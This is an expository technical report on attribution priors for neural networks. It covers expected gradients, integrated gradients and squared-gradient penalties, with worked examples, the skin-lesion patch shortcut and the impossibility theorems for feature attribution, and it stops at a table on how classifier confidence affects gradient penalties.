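# Expected gradients and squared-gradient penalties as attribution priors for neural networks: what they cost and what they achieve

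## Explanations as part of the training loss

An attribution prior is a term in a neural network's training loss that depends on the network's explanations rather than on its errors. These explanations are *attributions*, lists of numbers that measure how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. If a skin-cancer classifier's attributions are large on a coloured patch beside the mole, a developer can penalize those attributions and retrain the network, hoping its answers will then depend on the mole. This report covers two tools for doing this. Squared-gradient penalties act on the derivatives of a network's output or loss with respect to its input. Expected gradients is an explanation method that averages such derivatives between an input and reference inputs from the data, and developers can use it to explain a finished model or as part of the loss.

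### Two gradients

A neural network is a function f(x; θ), where x is a list of input features, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and θ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A classifier outputs a probability for each class. Training uses a loss, a single number that is large when the outputs disagree with the correct labels y. For classifiers this is usually cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. Backpropagation computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight by applying the chain rule layer by layer, from the output backwards. The optimiser then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats both steps over many batches of examples.

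Developers usually add a regulariser, a term that expresses a general preference among models that fit the data about equally well. The most familiar one, the sum of the squared weights times a factor that sets its strength, favours small weights whatever the task.

The backward pass can continue past the first layer of weights to compute the derivative with respect to the input, called the *input gradient*. The input gradient measures how the output (or the loss) would change if the photograph changed slightly and the network stayed the same, while the weight gradient measures how the loss would change if the weights changed slightly and the photograph stayed the same. In a one-layer model with output σ(w·x), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, the derivative of the output is σ′·xᵢ with respect to the weight wᵢ and σ′·wᵢ with respect to the input xᵢ.

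In a deep network, the input gradient depends on both the input and the weights θ of all the layers. Training can therefore change it, since a penalty on input gradients has a derivative with respect to θ. Computing that derivative requires differentiating through a gradient computation, which *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) describes for a wide range of networks.

### A shortcut that the labels leave open

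A widely used set of skin-lesion photographs comes from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive. The version used in *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) has 21,654 images, 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant. About half of the benign images, but none of the malignant ones, show a brightly coloured patch next to the lesion. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports 9,209 patched images. The patches have nothing to do with cancer. They come from a study of moles in children, whose researchers placed them beside healthy moles, according to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025).

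A network can classify those 9,209 photographs correctly either by judging the lesion or by checking for a patch. Cross-entropy is the same for both rules, so training on the labels alone does not favour the first. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the general problem underspecification, meaning that the training objective does not favour either of two features that lower the loss equally well. The patch is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the situations where people will use the model. In a clinic, for example, a melanoma may well have a patch next to it.

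More labels of the same kind would not help. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, describes a well-known case in which a model learnt from hospital records that asthma lowers the risk of dying of pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. Another ten thousand records from the same hospitals would have shown the same pattern. Ross argues that developers give a machine only questions and answers, whereas people who teach other people also give reasons. Data from more varied places can break such a pattern, but Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, point out that this may be impractical in healthcare. Discarding every patched photograph would remove the shortcut, but it would also remove more than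 two fifths of the data.

The skin-lesion case also serves to fix the terms that the rest depends on.

*Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (Liu and Avci, 2019) defines an attribution as a vector a = (a₁, …, aₙ) with one entry for each feature of the input x. For a linear model, the natural choice for each entry is the feature's value times its coefficient. Deep networks have no equally obvious choice, and the proposed methods give different attributions. For a photograph, the attribution is a heat map, and the worry is that it will be bright on a patch that should not affect the prediction.

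A *mask* marks the features that should not matter. For a patched photograph, it is a grid the same size as the image, with ones on the patch and zeros elsewhere. Rieger and colleagues generated their masks with a program that split each image into segments and selected those whose average colour was far from a typical Caucasian skin tone. But a mask covers only the cues its makers know about. Heo and colleagues noticed that the patched photographs also show the lesion at a different scale, which may make them easier to classify even if the model ignores the patch, and the patch mask does not cover that cue.

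*Reliance* is the degree to which the output changes when one feature changes and everything else stays the same. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* tests it directly by blending patches cut from other images into photographs of melanomas and recording the effect on the prediction. Reliance differs from recognition, because a network may contain an accurate internal signal for the presence of a patch and still give the same diagnosis whether or not the patch is there.

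*Worst-group accuracy* is an indirect sign of reliance on the patch. It is the lowest accuracy among groups of test images split by label and by presence of the patch. In the tests of Heo and colleagues, an ordinarily trained network correctly classified 96.5% of the benign images with a patch, 79.6% of the malignant images and 55.9% of the benign images without a patch. The average over the three groups, about 77%, obscures the low accuracy in the last group. The fourth group, malignant lesions with a patch, would be the dangerous one, but it contains no images and can only be filled with edited photographs.

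### The general objective

With a regulariser on the weights, training looks for the θ that minimises

L(θ; X, y) + λ′·Ω′(θ),

where L is the task loss over the training inputs X and labels y. An attribution prior puts something else in the second place:

L(θ; X, y) + λ·Ω(Φ(θ, X)).

Φ(θ, X) is a table of attributions, with a row for each training example and a column for each feature. Ω turns this table into one number, the penalty. The factor λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty relative to the task loss, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) introduced this form. Its only technical requirement is that the penalty be differentiable with respect to the weights.

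A toy version of the patch problem shows why the change matters. Let x₁ represent the evidence in the lesion and x₂ the patch, and let the model be linear, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose both features equal 1 on every patched benign image and the correct output there is 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit these images perfectly, including (1, 0), which uses only the lesion, and (0, 1), which uses only the patch. Among these weights, the ordinary regulariser, w₁² + w₂², is smallest at (½, ½), so it favours a model that relies partly on the patch. A penalty on the squared input gradient for the patch alone, which in this model is w₂², is smallest at (1, 0).

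In a linear model, a developer doesn't need attributions for this, because w₂ belongs to the patch and can be penalised directly. In a deep image classifier, the patch can appear anywhere in the picture and the same weights process both the patch and the lesion, so no weight corresponds to the patch alone. Erion and colleagues give this as the motive for the whole approach, because people often know how a model should treat a feature but can't express that in terms of the parameters.

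That leaves two choices, the attribution method Φ and the property Ω that the attributions should have. Φ can be the plain input gradient, integrated gradients (which adds up gradients along the straight line from one reference input to the actual input), expected gradients, or a method that does not use gradients, such as contextual decomposition, which Rieger and colleagues favoured because it is less computationally demanding. With a mask, Ω can be the sum of the squared attributions inside it. Ω can also be the squared distance to a target value. Liu and Avci set the target to 0 for words such as "gay" in a classifier of toxic comments and, in a different experiment, to 1 for abusive words. A third option, which needs no mask or target, is to compare features with each other, for example by penalising large differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels.

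λ has no natural scale, because it has to make up for the units of whatever Φ and Ω produce. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, mostly used 1,000, which brought the two parts of their loss to a similar size. Liu and Avci searched from 1 to 10⁸ and settled on 10⁶ for the identity words. A value of λ from one set-up therefore says very little about another.

The word "prior" comes from statistics. Minimising squared error plus a multiple of the squared weights gives the most probable weights, assuming normally distributed errors and a prior belief that the weights are normally distributed around zero. Erion and colleagues interpret λ·Ω in the same way, as a prior belief about attributions on a logarithmic scale. A squared penalty on the patch then expresses the belief that attributions there scatter around zero, more tightly for larger λ. In *Learning Explainable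 Models Using Attribution Priors*, a version of the work under another title, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2020) write that priors carry information from people to a model, while attributions carry it from a model to people.

### Where the idea comes from

The squared-gradient penalty predates the interest in explanations. In 1992 Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun trained small networks with an extra loss term for the size of the input gradient over all features, to improve accuracy on new data. They derived the double-backpropagation formulas for a network with a single hidden layer. In 2017 Ross and colleagues added a mask that limits the penalty to features an annotator has marked as irrelevant. Their loss combines a term for "right answers" with a term for "right reasons", which is the squared input gradient at the marked features. If every feature is marked, the second term is close to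 the 1992 penalty.

Two groups moved from plain gradients to integrated gradients in 2019. Liu and Avci did so for text, to stop a classifier from treating the mere mention of a minority as abuse. Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, penalised how far attributions can move in the neighbourhood of each image, because invisible changes to an image can rearrange its heat map while the prediction stays the same. They also proved that their penalty reduces to the Drucker–LeCun penalty when the integral is estimated very crudely. In the same year, Erion and colleagues coined the term "attribution prior", identified the penalty of Ross and colleagues as its first instance, and extended the idea to any differentiable function of the attributions. They introduced expected gradients because integrated gradients were too slow to compute at every training step. The journal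 version of their paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.

The objective is still in use, with other quantities in place of Φ. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) describes a common recipe for small language models in which the target attributions come from a previously trained model rather than from people. The first model's biases may then end up in the target. In November 2026, Fel and colleagues kept the same sum of task loss and λ times a penalty, but penalised attributions to concepts inside the network instead of to pixels.

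### Three questions about a penalty on explanations

Discussions of attribution priors often conflate three questions: whether the attribution describes the model well, whether training lowers the attribution, and whether the model then stops using the feature. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

Ross and colleagues argue that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then constraining the explanations should change the behaviour. Rieger and colleagues make the same assumption. It can fail for the input gradient. Suppose the patch by itself pushes the probability of "benign" up to 0.999. The output curve is almost flat there, so a slight change to the patch hardly moves the probability and the gradient is close to zero, even though removing the patch altogether might reverse the diagnosis. This problem is called saturation, and it was one of the reasons Erion and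 colleagues wanted a different attribution. Constraining an imperfect attribution may still push the weights in a useful direction, though, so an inaccurate attribution does not rule out reducing the model's reliance on the patch.

Whether training lowers the attribution is a question of optimisation, and is the easiest of the three to check, by computing Φ on images or texts that the network has not seen. Liu and Avci reduced the average attribution of the word "gay" on test comments from 0.272 to 0.000. Chen and colleagues, however, found that their attribution term was still much larger than the task loss when training stopped, and suspected that the optimiser was the cause.

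The last question is the one that matters to a patient. Heo and colleagues give a small example in which the gradient along an irrelevant feature is nearly zero at all the training points, but the decision boundary still bends between them, so a larger change in that feature can alter the answer. *Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains image classifiers and screen-clicking agents with an objective of this form, and states that agreement between attributions and human annotations does not establish causal reliance. Evidence about reliance has to come from changing the feature itself, by pasting the patch in or painting it out. Worst-group accuracy is weaker evidence because it could climb from 55.9% without any change in how much the patch matters, if the network merely became more likely to answer "benign" and so gained accuracy on the unpatched benign photographs while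 losing it on the malignant ones.

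## Expected gradients as an explanation method

Saturation can occur even in a network with a single input. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for all larger x. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, so an attribution equal to the gradient gives the only feature no credit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) used this example to motivate integrated gradients, the method that expected gradients extends.

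Large networks saturate too. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* describes a photograph that an image classifier labels "fireboat" with a score of 0.999961. Multiplying each pixel value by its gradient and summing the products should roughly equal that score, but the sum is only 0.000046. Dimming the photograph step by step shows that the score is flat above a fifth of the original brightness. Nearly all of the rise happens in much darker versions of the picture, far from the original, where the gradient is taken.

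### Integrating from one reference

Integrated gradients collects the gradients along the whole way. It needs a reference input x′ to start from, and it follows the straight line from x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x, x′) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the position on the line, 0 at the reference and 1 at the input. The attribution of feature i is the feature's change from reference to input times the average gradient along the line. In the one-input network, with reference 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½ and the change is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the rise in the output. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using 20 to 300 points.

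The reference represents the absence of input features. People who blame an outcome on a cause usually imagine the same situation without that cause, but an image classifier can't take an image with a pixel missing, so the reference supplies a replacement value. Sundararajan and colleagues advise using a neutral input that the network scores near zero, such as an all-black image.

With a black reference image, the factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′) is 0 for every black pixel in the photograph, so those pixels receive no attribution even if they belong to the black back of a killer whale. A reference of any other single colour has the same effect on pixels of that colour. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives a medical example. If a model has correctly learnt that very low blood sugar is dangerous and the reference is all zeros, a blood sugar reading of 0 receives an attribution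 of 0, even though a patient with that reading would be dying.

Other single references also have problems. The image furthest from the input in every pixel avoids the blindness to pixels that match the reference, but it contains a lot of information about the input, so it represents absence poorly. A blurred copy favours fine detail, because blurring barely changes smooth regions. Random noise will match the input at a few pixels by chance. Averaging over many noise images reduces this last problem, but it makes the reference a distribution instead of a single image.

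### From an average of integrals to random draws

Expected gradients takes this step with real data. If D is a distribution of reference inputs with density p_D, the attribution is the integrated-gradients value averaged over D:

EGᵢ(x) = ∫ IGᵢ(x, x′) p_D(x′) dx′

Written like this, the method looks expensive, since it puts one integral inside another. With 200 references and 50 points on each line, a single explanation would take 10,000 gradient computations. Erion and colleagues noticed that both integrals are averages. Integrating over α from 0 to 1 is the same as averaging over an α drawn uniformly from that range, and weighting by p_D is the same as averaging over references drawn from D. The factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′) does not depend on α, so it can move inside, and the two integrals merge into one expectation:

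EGᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ ], with x′ drawn from D and α from U(0, 1)

An expectation can be estimated by sampling:

1. Draw a reference x′ from the training set and a number α between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient at the blended input x′ + α(x − x′), and multiply its entry for each feature i by (xᵢ − xᵢ′).
3. Repeat k times and average the results.

Each draw requires one gradient computation, which covers all the features at once. The estimate is correct on average for any k, and a larger k only reduces the noise, so very few draws per example can suffice during training.

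For example, let f = x₁·x₂, let the input be (2, 3), where the output is 6, and let D contain two equally likely references, (0, 0) and (2, 0). The gradient of f is (x₂, x₁). On the line from (0, 0), the blended input is (2α, 3α), so the average gradient is (1.5, 1). Multiplying by the feature differences, 2 and 3, gives attributions of 3 and 3. On the line from (2, 0), the first feature does not change, so its attribution is 0. The second changes by 3 with a constant gradient of 2, so its attribution is 6. Averaging over the two references gives attributions of 1.5 and 4.5. Their sum is 6, which equals the output at the input (6) minus the mean output at the references (0).

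Individual draws can be far from these values. With the baseline (0, 0), a draw at α = 0.2 gives 1.2 for each feature and a draw at α = 0.9 gives 5.4. With the baseline (2, 0), every draw gives 0 for the first feature and 6 for the second.

### Axioms, and which ones plain gradients fail

Nobody has a list of correct attributions to compare a method with. Sundararajan and colleagues considered judging methods by experiment, but with every test they could think of, they could not separate the effects of a bad attribution method from those of odd model behaviour or of feeding the model altered inputs. They therefore turned to axioms, which are properties that any reasonable attribution method should have.

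Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the output at x minus the output at the reference or, for expected gradients, minus the average output over the references. By the chain rule, the output changes with α at a rate equal to the sum over features of (xᵢ − xᵢ′) times the gradient with respect to feature i. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′), and averaging over references gives the result for expected gradients. Plain gradients fail this axiom because, in the saturated network, the attribution is 0 while the output difference is 1.

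The term "sensitivity" refers to two different requirements. The first is that if the input and the reference differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. Plain gradients fail this requirement too, on the same example. The second, often called the dummy axiom, is that a feature the function does not depend on must get an attribution of exactly 0. Gradients satisfy it because the derivative with respect to an unused feature is 0 everywhere. Erion and colleagues list this second version. The first is harder to apply when there are several references. For f(x) = x at x = 0 with references −1 and 1, one reference contributes +1 and the other −1, so the expected-gradients attribution is 0, even though the output at x = 0 differs from the output at either reference. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients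 Method*, noted that the original axioms covered only a single reference and worked out counterparts for distributions.

Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same attributions. For example, one network might compute x directly and another might compute it as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Plain gradients, integrated gradients and expected gradients all meet this requirement because gradients depend only on the function. The older methods DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation do not meet it, because they send finite differences back through the layers instead of derivatives, and the chain rule does not hold for finite differences.

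By linearity, the attributions for a·f₁ + b·f₂ are a times those for f₁ plus b times those for f₂. All three gradient methods have this property. Under symmetry, two features must receive equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the input and the reference. Plain gradients also satisfy symmetry. For expected gradients, the condition on the reference becomes a condition on D, which real data seldom meet. For example, with f = x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1) and references that average 0 for the first feature and 1 for the second, the attributions are 1 and 0.

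So plain gradients fail completeness and the first form of sensitivity, and both failures come from saturation.

Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that only path methods, which integrate gradients along some route from the reference to the input, satisfy the main axioms together. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that this is false as stated. The claim relied on a theorem from economics about dividing the cost of a shared project, where costs never fall as demands grow. But a network's output can fall as a feature grows, and then routes that double back also satisfy the axioms, although the theorem does not allow them. An additional axiom repairs the result by requiring that a function that never decreases gets no negative attributions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gave further sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients.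 The error in the original claim weakens the argument that the axioms leave no alternative, but it does not affect the proof that expected gradients is complete.

### Masking tests

Erion and colleagues also tested the method on synthetic data with 60 features and a label that is a linear function of them. In the main dataset, some features come in groups of three with a correlation of 0.99. They trained on 900 examples and tested on 100. For each test, they ranked the features by attribution, masked them in that order and measured how the model's output or error changed. The 18 metrics differ in whether the top-ranked features are removed or kept, whether the ranking uses positive, negative or absolute attribution, and whether masked features are replaced with their mean, with values resampled from the data or with values imputed from the other features. Higher scores are better.

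| Test | Expected gradients | Integrated gradients | Gradients | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove most positive, fill with mean | 3.612 | 3.539 | 0.035 | −0.053 |
| Remove most negative, fill with mean | 3.759 | 3.687 | 0.110 | 0.034 |
| Remove largest absolute, impute | 0.880 | 0.822 | 0.616 | 0.275 |
| Keep largest absolute, impute | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.887 | 0.715 |

Expected gradients came first on 17 of the 18 metrics, all but the one in the last row of the table. On a second dataset, with independent features, it came first or tied for first on all 18. But its margin over integrated gradients is small, around 2% on most metrics and 7% at best. The reported p-value of 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ is the chance of winning at least 17 out of 18 fair coin tosses. The 18 metrics are far from independent, though, because they share a dataset and overlap heavily. The p-value also measures how consistent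 the advantage is, not how large.

The gap between expected gradients and plain gradients is huge on the signed tests and much smaller on the absolute ones. The main reason is probably not saturation but that the plain gradient lacks the factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′), so its sign does not show whether a feature raised or lowered this particular output. In a linear model, for example, a feature with a positive weight and a below-average value lowers the output, but its gradient is still positive. Gradients multiplied by each feature's distance from its mean would have been a stronger comparison, since in an exactly linear model that product equals expected gradients.

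Erion and colleagues tested how many draws an explanation needs by comparing attributions from small samples with those computed from all 1,000 examples. The values settled by 100 to 200 draws, and the benchmark used 200. Images may need more. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used 500 and found that, for the same number of samples, the attributions from expected gradients missed the correct total by more than those from integrated gradients, because expected gradients must sample references as well as points on the line from reference to input.

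The same article reports masking tests on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. References from the training data did well when the test masked the highest-ranked pixels. Blurred references did about as well when the test masked pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a test may favour the reference most like its filling. When the test instead masked a box around the centre of the attribution map, every choice of reference scored only slightly better than random noise. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) uses examples and theory to argue that the ranking of attribution methods in masking tests depends heavily on how the masked pixels are filled. Erion and colleagues partly guard against this by using three fillings, but only on synthetic tables of numbers.

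*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that attributions for larger vision models are not consistently better at locating the relevant part of the image than those for smaller models. The methods tested included GradientSHAP, which is closely related to expected gradients.

### The choice of references

One objection to expected gradients is that the user still has to make an arbitrary choice, now of a distribution D instead of a reference x′. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* raises the possibility that choosing D only postpones the problem.

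In the journal version of their paper, Erion and colleagues say that the choice of references should depend on what one wants to explain. By default they use the whole training set as D, so the attributions explain why the output for x differs from the average output. If the goal is to explain why a network classifies a digit as a seven and not as a one, the references should all be ones. For an 80-year-old's predicted risk of death, it may help to use only other 80-year-olds as references, because otherwise age will get the largest attribution and the doctor will learn nothing new from it.

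This seems right, but it makes an attribution hard to interpret unless the reader knows D. About 43% of the skin-lesion photographs have a coloured patch, so if D is the whole set, an explanation compares a patched photograph partly with other patched photographs. If D contained only malignant lesions, no reference would have a patch, and the patch would usually get a larger attribution, even though the network is the same.

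*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes a case where a broad D would be a mistake. A bank has run a forecast twice with different inputs and wants to know which inputs account for the change. If the first run is the only reference, the sampling method estimates integrated gradients, and the attributions add up to the difference between the two forecasts. If D is broader, they add up to the difference between the second forecast and an average forecast instead of the change the bank wants to explain.

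*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) objects that expected gradients often gives too much credit to irrelevant background. A plausible reason is that two photographs hardly ever have the same background, so (xᵢ − xᵢ′) is nonzero almost everywhere and any gradient in the background adds to the attribution. But looking at a heat map can't settle whether the background was irrelevant to the network. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives an example using images of handwritten digits, where the top left corner of each image has a shade of grey that encodes the label. A simple edge detector traces the digits and looks like the better explanation. Expected gradients highlights the corner, and removing the corner from the test images confirms that the network relies on it.

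Other researchers have tried to do without a reference. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) integrates from a heavily blurred version of the image to the sharp one, which removes the need for a separate reference but still requires choosing the blur. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of the field that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they ask researchers to report the reference and the path with every heat map.

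### Blended inputs

Expected gradients evaluates the network at points on the line between an input and a reference. For photographs, these points are blends that look like double exposures. Networks are typically trained on ordinary photographs, so the gradients at these blends may have little to do with how the network handles real images. Drawing references from the training set does not solve this, because only the endpoints of the line are then real images.

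One reply is that most of the alternatives have the same weakness. Masking tests also feed the network images unlike any in its training data, so it is hard to use them to show that blending does harm. Another reply is to replace the straight line, which changes all pixels at the same rate. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) uses a path that changes the least important pixels first, which leaves less noise outside the object in its examples. The drawback is that this path differs for every network and input, whereas with a straight line one can draw a random α and compute a single gradient.

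Completeness does not protect against this, because the attributions add up to the correct total however strange the gradients between the end points are. Any extra increase in the output along the path is cancelled by a decrease before the end.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Many people encounter expected gradients through SHAP, a widely used software library for explaining predictions. Its documentation describes the library's gradient explainer as an implementation of expected gradients, with 200 samples by default, and as a way to approximate SHAP values, which are related to expected gradients but not the same.

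SHAP values derive from the Shapley value in game theory, which divides a payoff among players. Each player's share is the average amount that player adds on joining, taken over all possible joining orders. In a network, a feature joins by switching from its reference value to its actual value. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and therefore far too many orders to enumerate. Integrated gradients corresponds instead to the Aumann–Shapley value, which changes all the features together.

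The rules agree on the product example, where switching features in random order from the same two references also gives 1.5 and 4.5. They disagree on an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the function min(x₁, x₂) with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line from reference to input, x₁ is always the smaller value, so integrated gradients assigns 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Under the Shapley rule, the output rises only when whichever feature switches last does so, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the two answers somewhat subjective. The disagreement is not a sampling error, so drawing more samples will not bring expected gradients closer to ½.

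GradientShap, a method in the PyTorch explanation library Captum, adds random noise to the input and otherwise follows the expected gradients procedure. Its documentation states the conditions more carefully, saying that the result approximates SHAP values if the features are independent and the explanation model is linear. The independence assumption does not hold for pixels.

The term "SHAP value" is ambiguous. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) distinguishes versions that fill in absent features from a reference and a conditional version that averages over the data points sharing the values of the features present. The conditional version can give nonzero attributions to features that the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features, but the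 conditional version gave nonzero attributions to the other seven as well. Expected gradients would give those seven features attributions of 0, by the dummy axiom. This is an advantage for a penalty meant to change what a model does, because no change to the weights could reduce the model's use of a feature it already doesn't use.

### The impossibility theorems

The most serious objection is to completeness itself. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, a complete and linear attribution may be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves near the input. The paper defines integrated gradients with an average over references, so the theorem covers expected gradients.

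Three functions of a single feature x can all be 0 at the reference x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 2 but have different slopes at the input. The saturated function from the start of this section is flat there, x/2 is rising, and a third function, which climbs to 2 at x = 1 and then drops, is falling. Completeness forces the attribution to be 1 for all three, so a user who sees only the attribution can't tell whether a slightly larger x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. The argument extends to functions of many features because linearity lets us treat a feature that doesn't interact with the others on its own.

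The theorem concerns a user who wants to decide between two behaviours of a model near x, such as rising and falling, using a rule that takes the attribution and returns a verdict. For any such rule, the worst-case success rate over rising models and the worst-case success rate over falling models add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The theorem mainly assumes that some references lie outside the neighbourhood of x and that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near x with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough.

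The theorem shows that satisfying completeness and linearity does not make an attribution informative about local behaviour. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is inaccurate because integrated gradients satisfies both properties.

Plain gradients do better when the change to a feature is small enough. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always distinguishes models that respond to such a change from models that hardly respond, while complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing. This reverses the usual ranking, and the gradient succeeds because it depends only on the point x.

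The worst case may not be typical of trained models, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran tests on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They tested whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all, for changes of up to a tenth of the feature's range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to random guessing. The tests did not include expected gradients, but SHAP did poorly on the tabular data even with the training data as its references.

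*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a newer experiment that supports the same conclusion. The researchers compared the attributions of 116 features extracted from inside a language model with the effects of strengthening those features directly. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the size of the effect moderately well, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.28, but showed no significant correlation with its direction. The weights of a linear classifier, which are its gradient, did predict the direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

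Retraining a model can also change how it ranks features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a computer-checked argument, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. The core of the proof relies only on the fact that equally good models can rank the same features differently. This can happen with data like the groups of near-identical features in Erion and colleagues' benchmark.

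Expected gradients can be defended against Bilodeau and colleagues' criticism on the grounds that the method divides up the difference between the output at x and the average output over the references, so the model's behaviour far from x should count. This defence holds as long as nobody reads the attribution as a forecast of what happens when a feature changes. Developers who want to know whether a classifier relies on a coloured patch do want such a forecast, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again. If the model's output can't change faster than its input, their method is guaranteed to give no false alarms and, with about 20,000 runs, to detect over 90% of cases where a 5% change in ten pixels of a watermark can change the output by more than 1%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

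## Squared-gradient penalties

Plain gradients show whether the output responds to small changes in a feature, and one backward pass computes them for every feature. This makes them natural to penalise, even though they are a poor way to divide a prediction among the input features. Researchers differ over which derivative to square, and that choice determines what the penalty can remove.

### Four forms

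A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities p₁, …, p_K that add up to 1. The cross-entropy loss is L = −log p_c, where c is the correct class.

The oldest penalty squares the derivative of the loss:

λ · Σᵢ (∂L/∂xᵢ)²

*Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (Drucker and Le Cun, 1992) applied the squared-gradient penalty to the squared error, and *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) restated it for cross-entropy. The penalty sums the squared gradients over all features, so it needs no annotations.

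The masked penalty of Ross and colleagues differs in more than the mask:

λ · Σᵢ (mᵢ · ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log pₖ)²

Here mᵢ is the mask's entry for feature i. The inner sum runs over all classes, so the penalty doesn't depend on the correct label. Ross and colleagues also tried using only the log-probability of the predicted class, which gave comparable but slightly less stable results, perhaps because the predicted class switches at the decision boundary. They considered requiring large gradients on the relevant features instead, but nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and they should be small far from the boundary. They also preferred a soft penalty to deleting the marked features, because human masks can be wrong.

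A third form squares the gradient of one logit, usually that of the correct class:

λ · Σᵢ (∂f_c/∂xᵢ)²

The fourth covers the whole Jacobian, the table of derivatives with a row for each class and a column for each feature:

λ · Σₖ Σᵢ (∂fₖ/∂xᵢ)²

*Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) penalizes this sum, the squared Frobenius norm, to make classifiers less sensitive to disturbances. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that this penalty suppresses every entry of the table, whereas a penalty on the correct class acts on a single row. Any of the four can include a mask.

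### What confidence does to the penalty

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, write the loss gradient as

∂L/∂xᵢ = −∂f_c/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼ · ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ

As p_c approaches 1, the sum on the right approaches ∂f_c/∂xᵢ and the two terms cancel. With two classes the effect is easy to quantify. Let p be the probability of the correct class and d the derivative, with respect to one feature, of the correct logit minus the other one. The loss gradient is then −(1 − p)·d, and the gradient of the summed log-probabilities is (1 − 2p)·d. Squaring them gives these penalties:

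| Probability of the correct class | Squared loss gradient | Squared gradient of summed log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 d² | 0.64 d² |
| 0.5 | 0.25 d² | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 d² | 0.64 d² |
| 0.999 | 0.000001 d² | 0.996 d² |

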